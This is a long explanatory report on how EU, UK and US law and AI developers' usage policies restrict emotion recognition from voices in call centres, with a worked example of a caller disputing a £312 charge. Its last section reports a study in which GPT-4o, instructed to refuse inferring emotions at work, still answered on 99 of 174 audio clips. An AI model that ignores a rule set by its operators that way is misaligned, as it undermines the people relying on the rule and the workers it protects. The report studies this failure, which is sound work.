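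A debt collector might use software that detects fear in a debtor's voice and prompts the call worker to demand payment at that moment. The debtor's economic situation makes her vulnerable, and the prompt exploits that vulnerability. If she hands over her rent money and loses her flat, the harm is significant, so the system could well be illegal under Article 5(1)(b).

The woman with the £312 charge would have a much weaker case if the bank detected her distress and used it to sell her a more expensive account. A few euros a month probably isn't significant harm, even if the sales technique is unpleasant. The European Commission also considers lawful persuasion to be outside these bans.

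A caller would find either case hard to prove, because she doesn't know what appeared on the call worker's screen and can't easily show that she would have acted differently without it. The debt collector's logs, which she doesn't have, might show both.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The EU has changed some of the Act's dates, and many compliance guides still give the old ones. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The workplace ban was already in force and did not change. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, states that they rolled back nothing already in force.

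| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Notice to people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| High-risk duties for scoring callers or evaluating workers | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

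The percentages refer to worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the amended text, confirms that the Omnibus left the top fine at €35 million or 7%. A large company's limit is the higher of the two figures. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million for breaking the workplace ban and up to €60 million for failing to tell callers about the software. The authorities must keep each fine proportionate.

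Since August 2026 the bank has had to tell callers that it analyses their emotions, but under the Act's new timetable its vendor doesn't have to report the software's accuracy until December 2027, 16 months later. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the bodies that oversee compliance.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and the Commission's AI Office has only a limited role. An authority investigating a call centre will need the vendor's technical documents, because the dashboard may not show whether a worker's sentiment score comes from the voice or only from the transcript.

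Article 2(11) lets EU countries keep or adopt laws that protect workers better than the Act does, and lets unions negotiate stricter terms (the article is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission gives the example of a country that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. Article 2 has no matching clause for customers, although consumer law still applies to them.

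### What scoring does to call workers

The most recent evidence on workers whose calls are scored comes from the UK, where the ban doesn't apply. In Pannini and Benassi's survey, 81.3% of call-centre workers in telecoms and finance had their voices constantly recorded, typically with sentiment analysis. Employers present this as more consistent and objective than having supervisors listen to a sample of calls.

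A worker gets an unfair appraisal if her supervisor happens to hear her three worst calls of the month. Software that covers every call avoids this, and Pannini and Benassi also note that it makes recurring problems and gaps in training easier to find.

The union representatives interviewed, from eight call centres, mostly described drawbacks. Some workers' scores had dropped after the software arrived, and nobody could explain why. Workers couldn't see the criteria, so they didn't know what to change, and many managers had only a limited understanding of how the software worked. The representatives said the scoring caused considerable stress, partly because sentiment-related measures can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. For a worker who could earn £300 a month in bonuses, that is up to £120.

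The 40% figure is the highest that union representatives reported, not an average, and it doesn't come from payroll records. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the stress caused by sentiment scores from the stress caused by being recorded all day or by call-centre work in general. It also doesn't establish how many of the systems use the voice. If managers and suppliers are right that only the technical content of a call counts, most of these systems would fall outside the EU's ban too, and come under the rules on evaluating workers instead.

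Workers were less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. The Act will require some of this in the EU from December 2027, when companies must appoint people with the authority to oversee high-risk systems. It does less to address the complaint that employers consulted representatives only after deciding to buy the software. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system, but they can do so the day before it goes live unless national law requires more.

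The Act may still protect some British call workers, because it applies to companies outside the EU if they use the system's output inside the EU. If a call centre in Leeds handles calls for an Irish insurer and sends its workers' emotion scores to managers in Dublin, the ban should apply to those scores.

### Why workers and not callers

According to Recital 44, the ban exists mainly because the science is doubtful and because emotion recognition can lead to unfair treatment where power is unequal, as it is between employers and workers.

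The first reason, scientific doubt, can't explain why the Act treats call workers and callers differently, because a model that confuses fear with anger does so whoever is speaking. The European Commission accepts this in its 2026 draft, where it cites the same doubts as reasons for treating emotion recognition as high-risk outside the workplace.

Concerns about accuracy would, if anything, be a stronger reason to ban the scoring of callers than of workers. An employer has hundreds of hours of each worker's voice, all recorded on similar headsets, and could measure how she normally sounds when calm. A bank may have only four minutes of a customer's voice on a bad line.

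The case for the ban therefore has to rest mainly on unequal power, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls the main reason for it. That reason fits workers well, but it also fits some callers. Debtors can't choose who collects their debts, and people who need housing benefit can't choose which government to apply to. The Commission says in its 2026 draft that people who apply for essential benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authorities, much as it describes workers in its 2025 guidelines. Yet the Act allows a benefits office to infer a claimant's emotions from her voice, as long as it complies with the other rules.

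The Act gives such claimants some extra protection. A system that helps a public authority decide who gets essential benefits is high-risk under point 5(a) of Annex III, and the Commission's draft includes systems that only flag applications for a fraud check. If an EU council copied the trial in Harrow, its software would be high-risk on two grounds. But the second classification would add few duties, and none of the high-risk duties apply before December 2027.

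Defenders of the Act can point out that the software would assess a worker far more often than a caller. A worker who takes 40 calls a day for 220 days a year takes 8,800 calls. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of calm speakers, it will wrongly flag her about 880 times a year, but a customer who calls three times a year only about once every three years. If the software misreads her voice, perhaps because of an illness or an accent, it will do so all day, and her employer will collect the mistakes in one file.

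The worker also has fewer ways to avoid the software than a customer, who can often use the app, write a letter or change banks. A worker who objects may have to change jobs. And call workers are paid partly to sound pleasant to people who are shouting at them. If software checks whether they feel pleasant too, they can't keep their annoyance private.

The distinction between workers and callers can also be defended on practical grounds. An employer knows who its workers are, so it knows whom it may not score. If the Act banned scoring "vulnerable" callers, a bank would have to find out who was in debt, ill or frightened before analysing their voices, and it might well use emotion recognition to do so. A ban covering all callers would also rule out uses that can help them, such as an automated system that detects when a caller is upset and transfers her to a person.

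These are good reasons to protect workers with a simple ban, and they make lighter rules reasonable for a caller whose score only decides which queue she joins. They are weaker when the score can harm the caller. If a single false flag can stop a claimant's rent money, the number of calls matters little, and she can't avoid that risk by switching to another benefits office.

The Act could protect such callers without identifying them in advance. Legislators could forbid companies and authorities to refuse, delay or reduce a payment because of an emotion or intention inferred from someone's voice. The bank could still send an upset customer to a specialist, but it couldn't hold her £312 because her voice shook.

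## Limits from privacy, call-recording and lie-detector law

Several older laws already limit what a company can do with a caller's voice, though hardly any of them mention emotion. When someone rings their bank, data protection law covers what the bank records about them, wiretap law covers who may listen to the call, and biometric privacy law covers voice patterns that could identify them. Lie-detector law covers machines that judge whether they are honest. Software that is lawful under one of these laws can be unlawful under another, and callers' rights depend heavily on where they are when they ring.

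### A legal basis for the score

If a customer's call reaches a company's Dublin office, the GDPR applies. It requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and an anger score attached to a customer's account is personal data even if the score is wrong.

The bank can't easily claim that it needs the score to perform its contract with her, since people disputed card charges for decades without one. That leaves consent and legitimate interests. Consent has to be a free and active choice, so staying on the line after an announcement probably isn't enough. Consent isn't free if the bank won't discuss the charge until she agrees.

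To rely on legitimate interests, the bank must have a genuine purpose, need the analysis to achieve it, and show that the caller's interests don't outweigh its own. She can object for reasons related to her situation, and the bank must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the analysis is for direct marketing, the bank must stop when she objects, even if it has such grounds.

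### The Budapest Bank decision

In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority applied these rules to Budapest Bank. Its summary of the decision, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is on the website of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. The bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night its software searched the new recordings for keywords, estimated each caller's emotional state and ranked the callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the list to choose whom to call back and ask what was wrong. The software kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

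The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), adds that the software measured silences, interruptions, and the speed, volume and tone of speech. The bank also used it to assess employees' performance from their voices. The authority's investigation covered the bank's use of the software between May 2018 and September 2021.

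This was a fairly mild use of emotion recognition for callers. When a call scored high, an employee reviewed it before someone phoned the caller to offer help. The bank got into trouble mostly because of what it hadn't disclosed.

The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control and preventing complaints, but according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge it contained nothing of substance about voice analysis. It also omitted one of the bank's main purposes, keeping customers from leaving. The bank admitted that callers didn't know about the analysis and said that telling them would have made the introduction to each call too long, though a one-sentence notice would have taken about four seconds. The bank had also concluded that it had no technical way to let callers object, but it continued the analysis.

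The bank relied on legitimate interests, but its case failed for several reasons. It did not separate its two interests, keeping customers and running its call centre efficiently, so nobody could weigh either one against the callers' rights. It asserted that the analysis was necessary but never examined whether it was proportionate. In its own impact assessment, the bank rated the analysis as high-risk and proposed safeguards that did not exist in practice. It also argued that the system stored no identifiable data, but every call had a number that could be traced to a customer.

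The authority also considered the technology too poor to achieve the bank's aims in a proportionate way, according to Lewis Silkin. The accuracy figures therefore matter legally, because a bank will have trouble arguing that it needs an analysis to find angry customers if most of the customers the analysis flags are not angry.

The authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) and ordered it to stop analysing callers' emotions unless it could do so in compliance with the GDPR. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker entry *Budapest Bank Zrt* ranks the fine first among 75 in Hungary.

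Lawyers disagree about whether a better-run version of the bank's call analysis would have been legal. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the authority accepted only freely given, informed consent as a basis for analysing emotions in the voice. CMS, in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, says the authority "hinted" at this but didn't declare AI analysis of calls unlawful. The authority's own summary fits CMS's reading better, since the authority let the bank resume the analysis if it complied, and there is no statement in the summary that consent is the only acceptable basis.

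Even on that reading, the Dublin bank would have to tell the woman about the analysis before it starts and give her a way to refuse that takes effect during the call because, as CMS points out, a right to object is little use once the processing is over. The authority also treated retaining customers by keeping them happy as a marketing purpose. If other authorities agree, the bank would have to honour any objection to using her score to send her to the retention queue, without weighing its own interests.

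### Health, identity and decisions by software

The GDPR has stricter rules for special-category data, which include health data and biometric data that a company uses to identify someone uniquely. An anger score is normally neither. If a bank also uses a caller's voice as a password, the stricter rules apply to the voice pattern it stores for that purpose.

Voice analysis can also produce health data, which EU law protects as a special category. The EU's Court of Justice held in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal something sensitive only by inference. Labelling a caller "sad" on a dashboard probably doesn't meet that test, but "possible depression" does, and the bank would then need her explicit consent or another narrow exception. The list of articles that Budapest Bank breached doesn't include the one on special-category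 data, so that decision doesn't support the view that every emotion score is health data.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing a caller's queue probably isn't significant enough, but holding back most of a caller's rent money could well be.

Having an employee make the final decision may not prevent a finding of automated decision-making. Lewis Silkin reports that the Hungarian authority made such a finding against Budapest Bank because the software's ranking influenced the employees who decided. The firm calls this questionable, and the list of breaches does not include Article 22. But the Court of Justice took a similar approach in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A fraud team that holds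 every refund when the caller's voice score is high would be in much the same position as that lender.

### The British regulator's warning

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people*, which warned organisations about analysing emotion from speech, faces, gait and heartbeats. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said these technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever." He added that the ICO had not yet seen any emotion AI develop in a way that met data protection requirements. The ICO said it would investigate organisations that put vulnerable people at risk.

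In its June 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) calls the science behind inferring emotions and intentions from physical or behavioural characteristics "highly contested" (*Where we will focus*). It doesn't ban such systems, but promises a "high bar" for their lawful use (*Our plan of action*). The Dutch data protection authority also warned in 2025 that emotion recognition rests on disputed assumptions.

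British companies still don't know exactly what standard they must meet. The ICO's March 2026 progress report, *AI and biometrics strategy update*, lists only agentic AI under emerging risks and does not mention emotion inference. According to BABL AI's *ICO Unveils Guidance on Lawful Biometric Recognition*, the ICO had not finalised its planned guidance on biometric classification, which would cover emotion recognition.

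In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox explains that the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition on automated decisions with a more permissive system based on safeguards, from 5 February 2026. If the woman rings a British branch, the bank may in principle let software hold her refund, provided that it tells her about the decision and lets her put her side, get a person to intervene and contest the result. Decisions that use special-category data remain tightly restricted. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*, they require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If the bank relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

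The bank still needs a legal basis for analysing her voice, and the ICO's doubts about the science make that harder to establish. The ICO consulted on guidance about the new rules until 29 May 2026.

### Who else is listening in California

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 wiretap law, restricts who may listen to or record a call, regardless of what they infer from it. Section 631 forbids outsiders from tapping a call or secretly learning its contents while it is in progress. Section 632 forbids anyone, including participants, from recording a confidential call without the consent of everyone on the line. A successful plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, so a class action over 10,000 calls could ask for $50 million.

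A bank is a party to its own calls, so it can't eavesdrop on them in the sense of section 631. But most call analytics runs on a vendor's servers, and courts disagree about whether the vendor is an outsider. Some judges treat the vendor as an extension of the company that hired it, like a tape recorder, unless the vendor uses the calls for its own purposes. Others consider it an outsider if it could use them that way, even if it doesn't.

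*Ambriz v. Google* is the best-known of these cases. The plaintiffs had called companies including Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. They alleged that they spoke to a virtual agent and then to a person, unaware that Google was listening and transcribing, according to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws*. In an early version of the complaint, quoted in the court's order in *Ambriz v. Google LLC*, they also alleged that Google was "analyzing customer intent".

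The court dismissed that version of the complaint in June 2024 but let the plaintiffs amend it. On 10 February 2025, it refused to dismiss the amended complaint. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), it may be enough at this stage that Google could use the calls, whatever it did with them.

The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint twice more, and Google has again asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports Google's main argument that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers that outside providers would record and assist with their calls. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) dates Google's last reply to 10 September 2026. Three years after the suit began, the parties still dispute whether the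 complaint is adequate, and no court has found that Google broke the law.

A case against the vendor Invoca concerns emotion more directly. The plaintiffs say Invoca recorded and analysed AT&T's customer calls without their consent. Judge Hernán Vera let the case proceed in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025). *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the allegations included undisclosed sentiment detection and that the court adopted the capability test. Judge Susan Illston had chosen the same test three months earlier in a case about an AI system that takes pizza orders, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). At this stage judges assume that the plaintiffs'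 allegations are true, so these rulings decide only that such claims can go forward.

Federal law is more favorable to vendors. In January 2026 a court in Illinois dismissed a patient's claim against the phone platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental over the live transcription and sentiment analysis of patients' calls. The federal Wiretap Act exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business. According to Farley and Saladrigas, the court reasoned that AI analysis was part of the service RingCentral sold. On that reasoning, a vendor might improve its legal position by making emotion analysis more central to its product. The dismissal wasn't final, and the patient filed an amended complaint in February 2026, according to the National Law Review.

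In July 2026 a Californian filed another suit, this time against SoundHound AI, whose researchers built the live detector of negative emotion described earlier, over its telephone ordering system for restaurants. The complaint concerns interception and transcription and relies on section 632.7 of CIPA, which covers mobile and cordless calls even if they aren't confidential, as Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) point out in *The Wave Continues to Build*.

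If the woman calls from Los Angeles, the bank should tell her, before any audio reaches the vendor, that an outside company will analyse the call as it happens. Farley and Saladrigas warn that the standard "this call may be recorded" may not be enough. The bank should also choose a vendor that can't use the audio for its own products, which helps most if the limit is technical as well as contractual. A vendor that only transcribes the call still listens to it, so switching to a transcript-only system, the obvious way to avoid the EU's emotion rules, wouldn't help here.

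### Is a mood score a voiceprint?

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to get informed written consent before it collects certain biometric identifiers, including fingerprints, scans of face geometry and voiceprints. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

The act doesn't define "voiceprint", but the word is usually understood to mean a pattern that can identify a speaker. A score of "angry, 0.82" or an average pitch can't do that. On this view, a simple classifier that calculates a few averages and discards them doesn't collect a voiceprint, although the same averages count as biometric data under the EU's AI Act.

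The argument is weaker for large neural networks, because the numbers they produce for each clip can encode the speaker's identity as well as emotion. He et al. played GPT-4o recent clips of twelve public figures, excluding clips whose words revealed the speaker. When the model gave a name, it was correct for 72% of Kamala Harris's clips and 12% of the poet Ocean Vuong's. He et al. suggest that such models may hold voiceprint information in a way that triggers BIPA. But recognising a famous politician doesn't show that a vendor's system could identify one bank customer. A company that keeps only the final score also has a better defence than one that keeps the numbers used to produce it.

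In June 2026 a federal judge refused to end an Illinois woman's claim that Meta collects voiceprints. The parties still dispute whether Meta obtained her recordings in a way capable of identifying her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. The case may help to settle how much that capability matters.

The woman with the £312 charge would probably have no BIPA claim against her bank even if the courts read the act broadly, because it exempts financial institutions covered by the main federal law on financial privacy. The vendor may not be exempt, so it would be wise to get her written consent through the bank when she opens her account, or to keep nothing that could identify her.

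Illinois also has one of the few recent American laws that name emotion detection. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. It could affect a counselling line, but not a bank. California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, also name emotion recognition, and require many businesses to carry out a risk assessment before using personal information to train such systems.

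### Machines that judge honesty

California Penal Code section 637.3 forbids anyone in the state to use a system that examines or records "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to determine whether someone's statements are true without that person's express written consent in advance. Police officers are exempt. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000, whichever is greater.

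The section applies to customers as well as workers, whether or not the machine works. This helps callers, because voice stress analysers have done badly in controlled tests.

An anger score that only decides which queue a caller joins falls outside section 637.3, because it isn't used to judge whether she is telling the truth. If the bank treats the shake in her voice as a sign that she is lying about the payment, it probably needs her express written consent, and a recorded announcement doesn't meet that requirement. A sentence deep in the account terms might count as writing, but she could reasonably argue that her consent wasn't express.

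Vendors that sell "risk" scores would say that their scores don't determine truth or falsity. A court might focus instead on the insurer's use of the scores to investigate people whose answers sounded risky. But section 637.3 is a penal statute, and courts tend to read those narrowly when the wording is unclear.

Workers have separate federal protection under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an employee or job applicant take a lie-detector test. It also bars them from using the results of one. The act's definition of a lie detector names polygraphs and voice stress analyzers and includes any similar device used to give an opinion on a person's honesty, so renaming a product would do little to avoid the ban.

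The act allows some polygraph tests, for instance when an employer is investigating a theft and reasonably suspects a particular employee, but this exception covers only the polygraph. A bank that suspects a call worker of selling card details may be able to ask her to take a polygraph test, under strict conditions, but it can't run her recorded calls through a voice stress analyser to see whether she is lying. It also couldn't copy the screening that iOCO describes in South Africa if the software judges which applicants are dishonest. A coaching tool that labels her tone "tense" is probably lawful under this act, as long as nobody uses the label to decide whether to believe her.

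The Employee Polygraph Protection Act exempts federal, state and local government employers, as well as tests on customers. If the woman with the £312 charge rings from outside California, the Act doesn't protect her, though it does protect the person who answers her call.

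## What AI developers forbid and what their models do

Instead of buying call analytics software, a bank can rent a general-purpose audio model and ask it how a caller sounds. The model's developer then adds its own limits to the legal ones. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model. A trained refusal is when the model declines a request because the developer trained it to, whoever is asking.

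A model may answer a question that its developer's usage policy forbids customers to ask, or refuse one that the policy allows. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, while its usage policies cover what people may do with them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* warns that the company's safeguards may block an output even when the customer hasn't broken any rules.

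Both companies can cut off customers who break their rules. The woman with the £312 charge can do little to enforce either policy, because she has no contract with the developer and probably doesn't know which model her bank uses.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its models to infer a person's emotions at work or in education, unless there is a medical or safety need. An earlier version has the same clause. The clause closely follows the EU AI Act's workplace ban but applies to OpenAI's customers everywhere, so a British or American bank that the Act doesn't cover still may not use an OpenAI model to score its call workers' moods.

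The clause doesn't mention biometric data either. The European Commission reads a limit to biometric data into the Act, so the Act probably allows an employer in Dublin to look for irritation in transcripts. OpenAI's wording covers inferences from any source, so the same employer could comply with the Commission's guidelines and still break its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* doesn't resolve this, since it tells customers not to infer emotions at work and refers them to the Commission's guidance on their own legal duties.

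Anthropic's clause is broader and isn't limited to workplaces. In a list of banned surveillance uses, Anthropic forbids customers to "build or support emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. On its own, the clause would protect every caller. But a passage after the list exempts analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on a financial account or analysis in a consumer app where the user has opted in.

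Whether Anthropic's ban applies therefore depends on what counts as agreement, and the policy doesn't specify whether a caller agrees by staying on the line after an announcement. That probably isn't consent under the GDPR, but Anthropic could accept a lower standard in its own contract. The passage doesn't exclude workers, so a call worker's agreement might lift the ban too. That agreement wouldn't make the practice legal in the EU, and Anthropic separately requires customers to obey the law.

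OpenAI's policy makes no exception for workers who agree, so it is stricter than Anthropic's for call workers, but Anthropic's is stricter for callers. The table applies both policies to the bank. Most of its answers are interpretations, because neither company gives call-centre examples.

| What the bank wants to do | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Score a call worker's mood from her voice | Forbidden | Forbidden unless she has agreed |
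| Score her mood from a transcript | Forbidden, read literally | Forbidden unless she has agreed, read literally |
| Label the caller "angry" to choose her queue | Probably allowed | Forbidden unless she has agreed |
| Hold the refund automatically because her voice shook | Probably forbidden | Forbidden unless she has agreed |
| Track the share of angry calls each month | Probably allowed | Unclear |

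The third row is less certain for OpenAI than it looks, because OpenAI also forbids classifying individuals based on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". If "biometric data" has the same meaning as in the AI Act, this rule covers an anger label based on pitch, and the bank couldn't use one on callers. But that reading would make the separate clause on workplaces redundant for voices, so the narrower reading seems more likely. A careful bank would still ask OpenAI before relying on it.

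Two other OpenAI rules apply to the refund. Customers may not predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling, and they may not automate high-stakes financial decisions without human review. The £312 ought to count as high-stakes, though a bank might not see it that way, because it is most of a month's rent and OpenAI's definition includes anything that materially affects a person's consequential interests.

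Anthropic also bans scoring people's trustworthiness without telling them or getting their consent, so a secret fraud score for callers would break its policy even if it ignored emotion. The policy lists high-risk uses, including evaluating workers, deciding insurance claims and determining who gets public benefits. For these uses, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation and have the authority to change it, and the company must tell the person affected that it used AI. Card refunds aren't obviously on the list. An insurer may pay a claim on the model's recommendation without human review, where the law allows, but it may not reject one without that review.

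The last row is unclear because Anthropic permits "aggregated or anonymized analysis" only if it isn't used for the purposes on the banned list, which includes inferring emotions. Read strictly, that condition rules out counting angry calls after a billing mistake, even though this looks like the harmless kind of analysis the exception is meant to allow.

Usage policies are less effective at controlling models that customers train themselves. OpenAI points out that training another model on its models' outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards, and it forbids customers to build substitutes for its models this way. The SoundHound researchers similarly trained their small detector on Gemini's labels. Such a detector only outputs a score, so it has no trained refusals. It's also debatable whether such a narrow model would count as a substitute for a general-purpose one.

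### Google, Microsoft and Hume AI

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy doesn't mention emotion. It forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. It also forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as finance and employment without human supervision. Under those rules, the bank could label the caller "angry" to choose her queue if it met the legal requirements, but it couldn't let software alone refuse her a refund. A call worker's protection would depend on local law and on whether the scoring counted as monitoring without consent.

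Microsoft went beyond setting policy in June 2022, when it announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotional states from images of faces. New customers lost access to the feature at once, and existing ones had about a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, gave three reasons: experts don't agree on what "emotions" are, the inferences may not hold across regions and groups of people, and the practice raises privacy concerns. The withdrawal covered only faces, although the first two reasons apply just as well to voices.

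Withdrawing emotion recognition works well when a service offers it as a separate function, because customers can no longer call it. A general-purpose audio model has no such function to remove, and anyone who can ask it to describe a recording can also ask it to describe the speaker's mood.

A bank that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud must also follow Microsoft's rules. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* applies its content requirements to everything customers put into the models, including the speech recogniser Whisper, and to everything the models produce. Those requirements would cover both the recording of the bank call and its transcript.

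Hume AI sells emotion-aware voice models, so it can't realistically ban emotion inference. Its documentation has instead described the scores as estimates of how people would interpret an expression, and warned customers not to treat them as readings of what the speaker feels. Research on voices supports this limited claim best. A bank that bought the scores and wrote "angry about disputed charge" in a customer's file would be ignoring that warning.

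### When GPT-4o should refuse and when it should hedge

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) is a safety report on the company's first model to process speech end to end. It sets out detailed rules for questions about a speaker and divides these questions into two groups.

An "ungrounded inference" is a conclusion about a speaker that the audio alone couldn't establish. OpenAI's examples include inferences about race, occupation, religious beliefs, personality, intelligence, appearance and criminal history. The company trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for such inferences, so the model should decline to say how intelligent a speaker is.

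"Sensitive trait attribution" means inferring something about a speaker that the audio could plausibly establish, such as accent or nationality. In these cases GPT-4o should answer but hedge, for example by saying the speaker sounds British.

Neither list of examples includes emotion. Under the definitions, the answer would depend on what the bank asks. A recording can plausibly show that a caller sounds agitated, so a hedged answer would fit. It can't show by itself whether she feels angry or frightened, much less whether she is lying about the payment, so those questions look ungrounded. This distinction fairly closely matches the evidence on what voices reveal, but OpenAI didn't publish it as a rule, and a model trained on other examples might not have learned it.

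OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers look for problems with GPT-4o before its release. The testers spoke 45 languages between them, and "emotional perception" was among the topics they covered. The system card gives no separate score for that topic.

On questions from the two groups, an early version of GPT-4o behaved correctly 60% of the time and the released version 84%. The single figure doesn't show which mistakes remained. If the test had 50 questions of each kind, a model could score 84% by mishandling 16 accent questions, which would be annoying, or by answering 16 ungrounded questions and telling the customer how intelligent the speakers were, which would be much worse.

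OpenAI reported wrongful compliance and wrongful refusal separately for a related task, naming a speaker from their voice. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83%. It complied with 83% of legitimate requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, up from 70%.

OpenAI also ran its evaluations on synthetic speech, which it notes may miss differences in intonation and valence. Those differences matter most for inferring emotion, so a model could pass these tests and still behave differently when a real caller's voice shakes.

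### What the Model Spec says about callers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which covers its models more generally, ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer, meaning the company that builds a product on the model, and then those of the user. If the bank builds a call-scoring tool on a model, it is the developer.

The caller isn't on this list. Her voice reaches the model as audio data inside someone else's message, and the Spec gives such data no authority. If she says "I don't want a computer analysing how I sound", the model may use her words as information but isn't supposed to obey them. Without this rule, anyone could hijack a system by recording an instruction. But the rule also means that a caller can't opt out by objecting unless the bank has told the model to respect her wishes. If she is talking to an automated assistant, she counts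 as a user, but the bank's instructions still outrank hers.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the others as honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. These values are too general to settle whether a model should label a caller angry. Faithfulness to the bank's intent is a reason to answer, while care for the caller might be a reason to hedge or refuse.

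In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and reports that the ranking of instructions is basically unchanged, but that OpenAI's description of its highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking applicable laws. That could matter for call workers. If a bank in Dublin asks the model to score an employee's mood from her voice, the model has grounds to refuse because EU law prohibits this.

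But the model needs evidence that the voice belongs to an employee. A seven-second clip doesn't identify the speaker's job, and the bank may not say where it is located. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation, how its answer will be used, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The usage policy avoids this problem because it applies to the bank, which knows whose voice it is sending.

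The models don't always follow the Spec either. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. OpenAI's reasons include that training lags behind changes to the document and can't cover every situation.

### How often models refuse

The Princeton researchers who ran the promotion experiment also tested whether GPT-4o would follow a rule against inferring emotions at work. They took 174 clips from CREMA-D, in which eight actors, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups, spoke 12 neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. The researchers told GPT-4o that the clips came from a client's conversation with a paralegal and asked which of the two emotions the speaker expressed. They also instructed it to refuse to infer anyone's emotions in a workplace or in education.

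GPT-4o refused on 75 of the 174 clips (43.1%) and answered on the other 99. Among those it answered, it correctly identified 33 of 39 happy clips (84.6%) and 29 of 60 angry ones (48.3%), mistaking the other 31 angry clips for happy ones. Guessing between the two options would get about half right, so GPT-4o did no better than chance on anger, which human listeners usually find one of the easiest emotions to hear. A bank that relied on it to find angry callers would have missed about half of them if its customers sounded like these actors.

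When the researchers gave GPT-4o only the transcripts, it refused every time. He and colleagues conclude that it recognised the workplace setting in text, and that the audio interfered with its ability to follow the rule. Another possible explanation is that refusing was easier, because the sentences were deliberately neutral and a transcript gave the model nothing to base an answer on. Transcripts with obviously angry words would be a better comparison.

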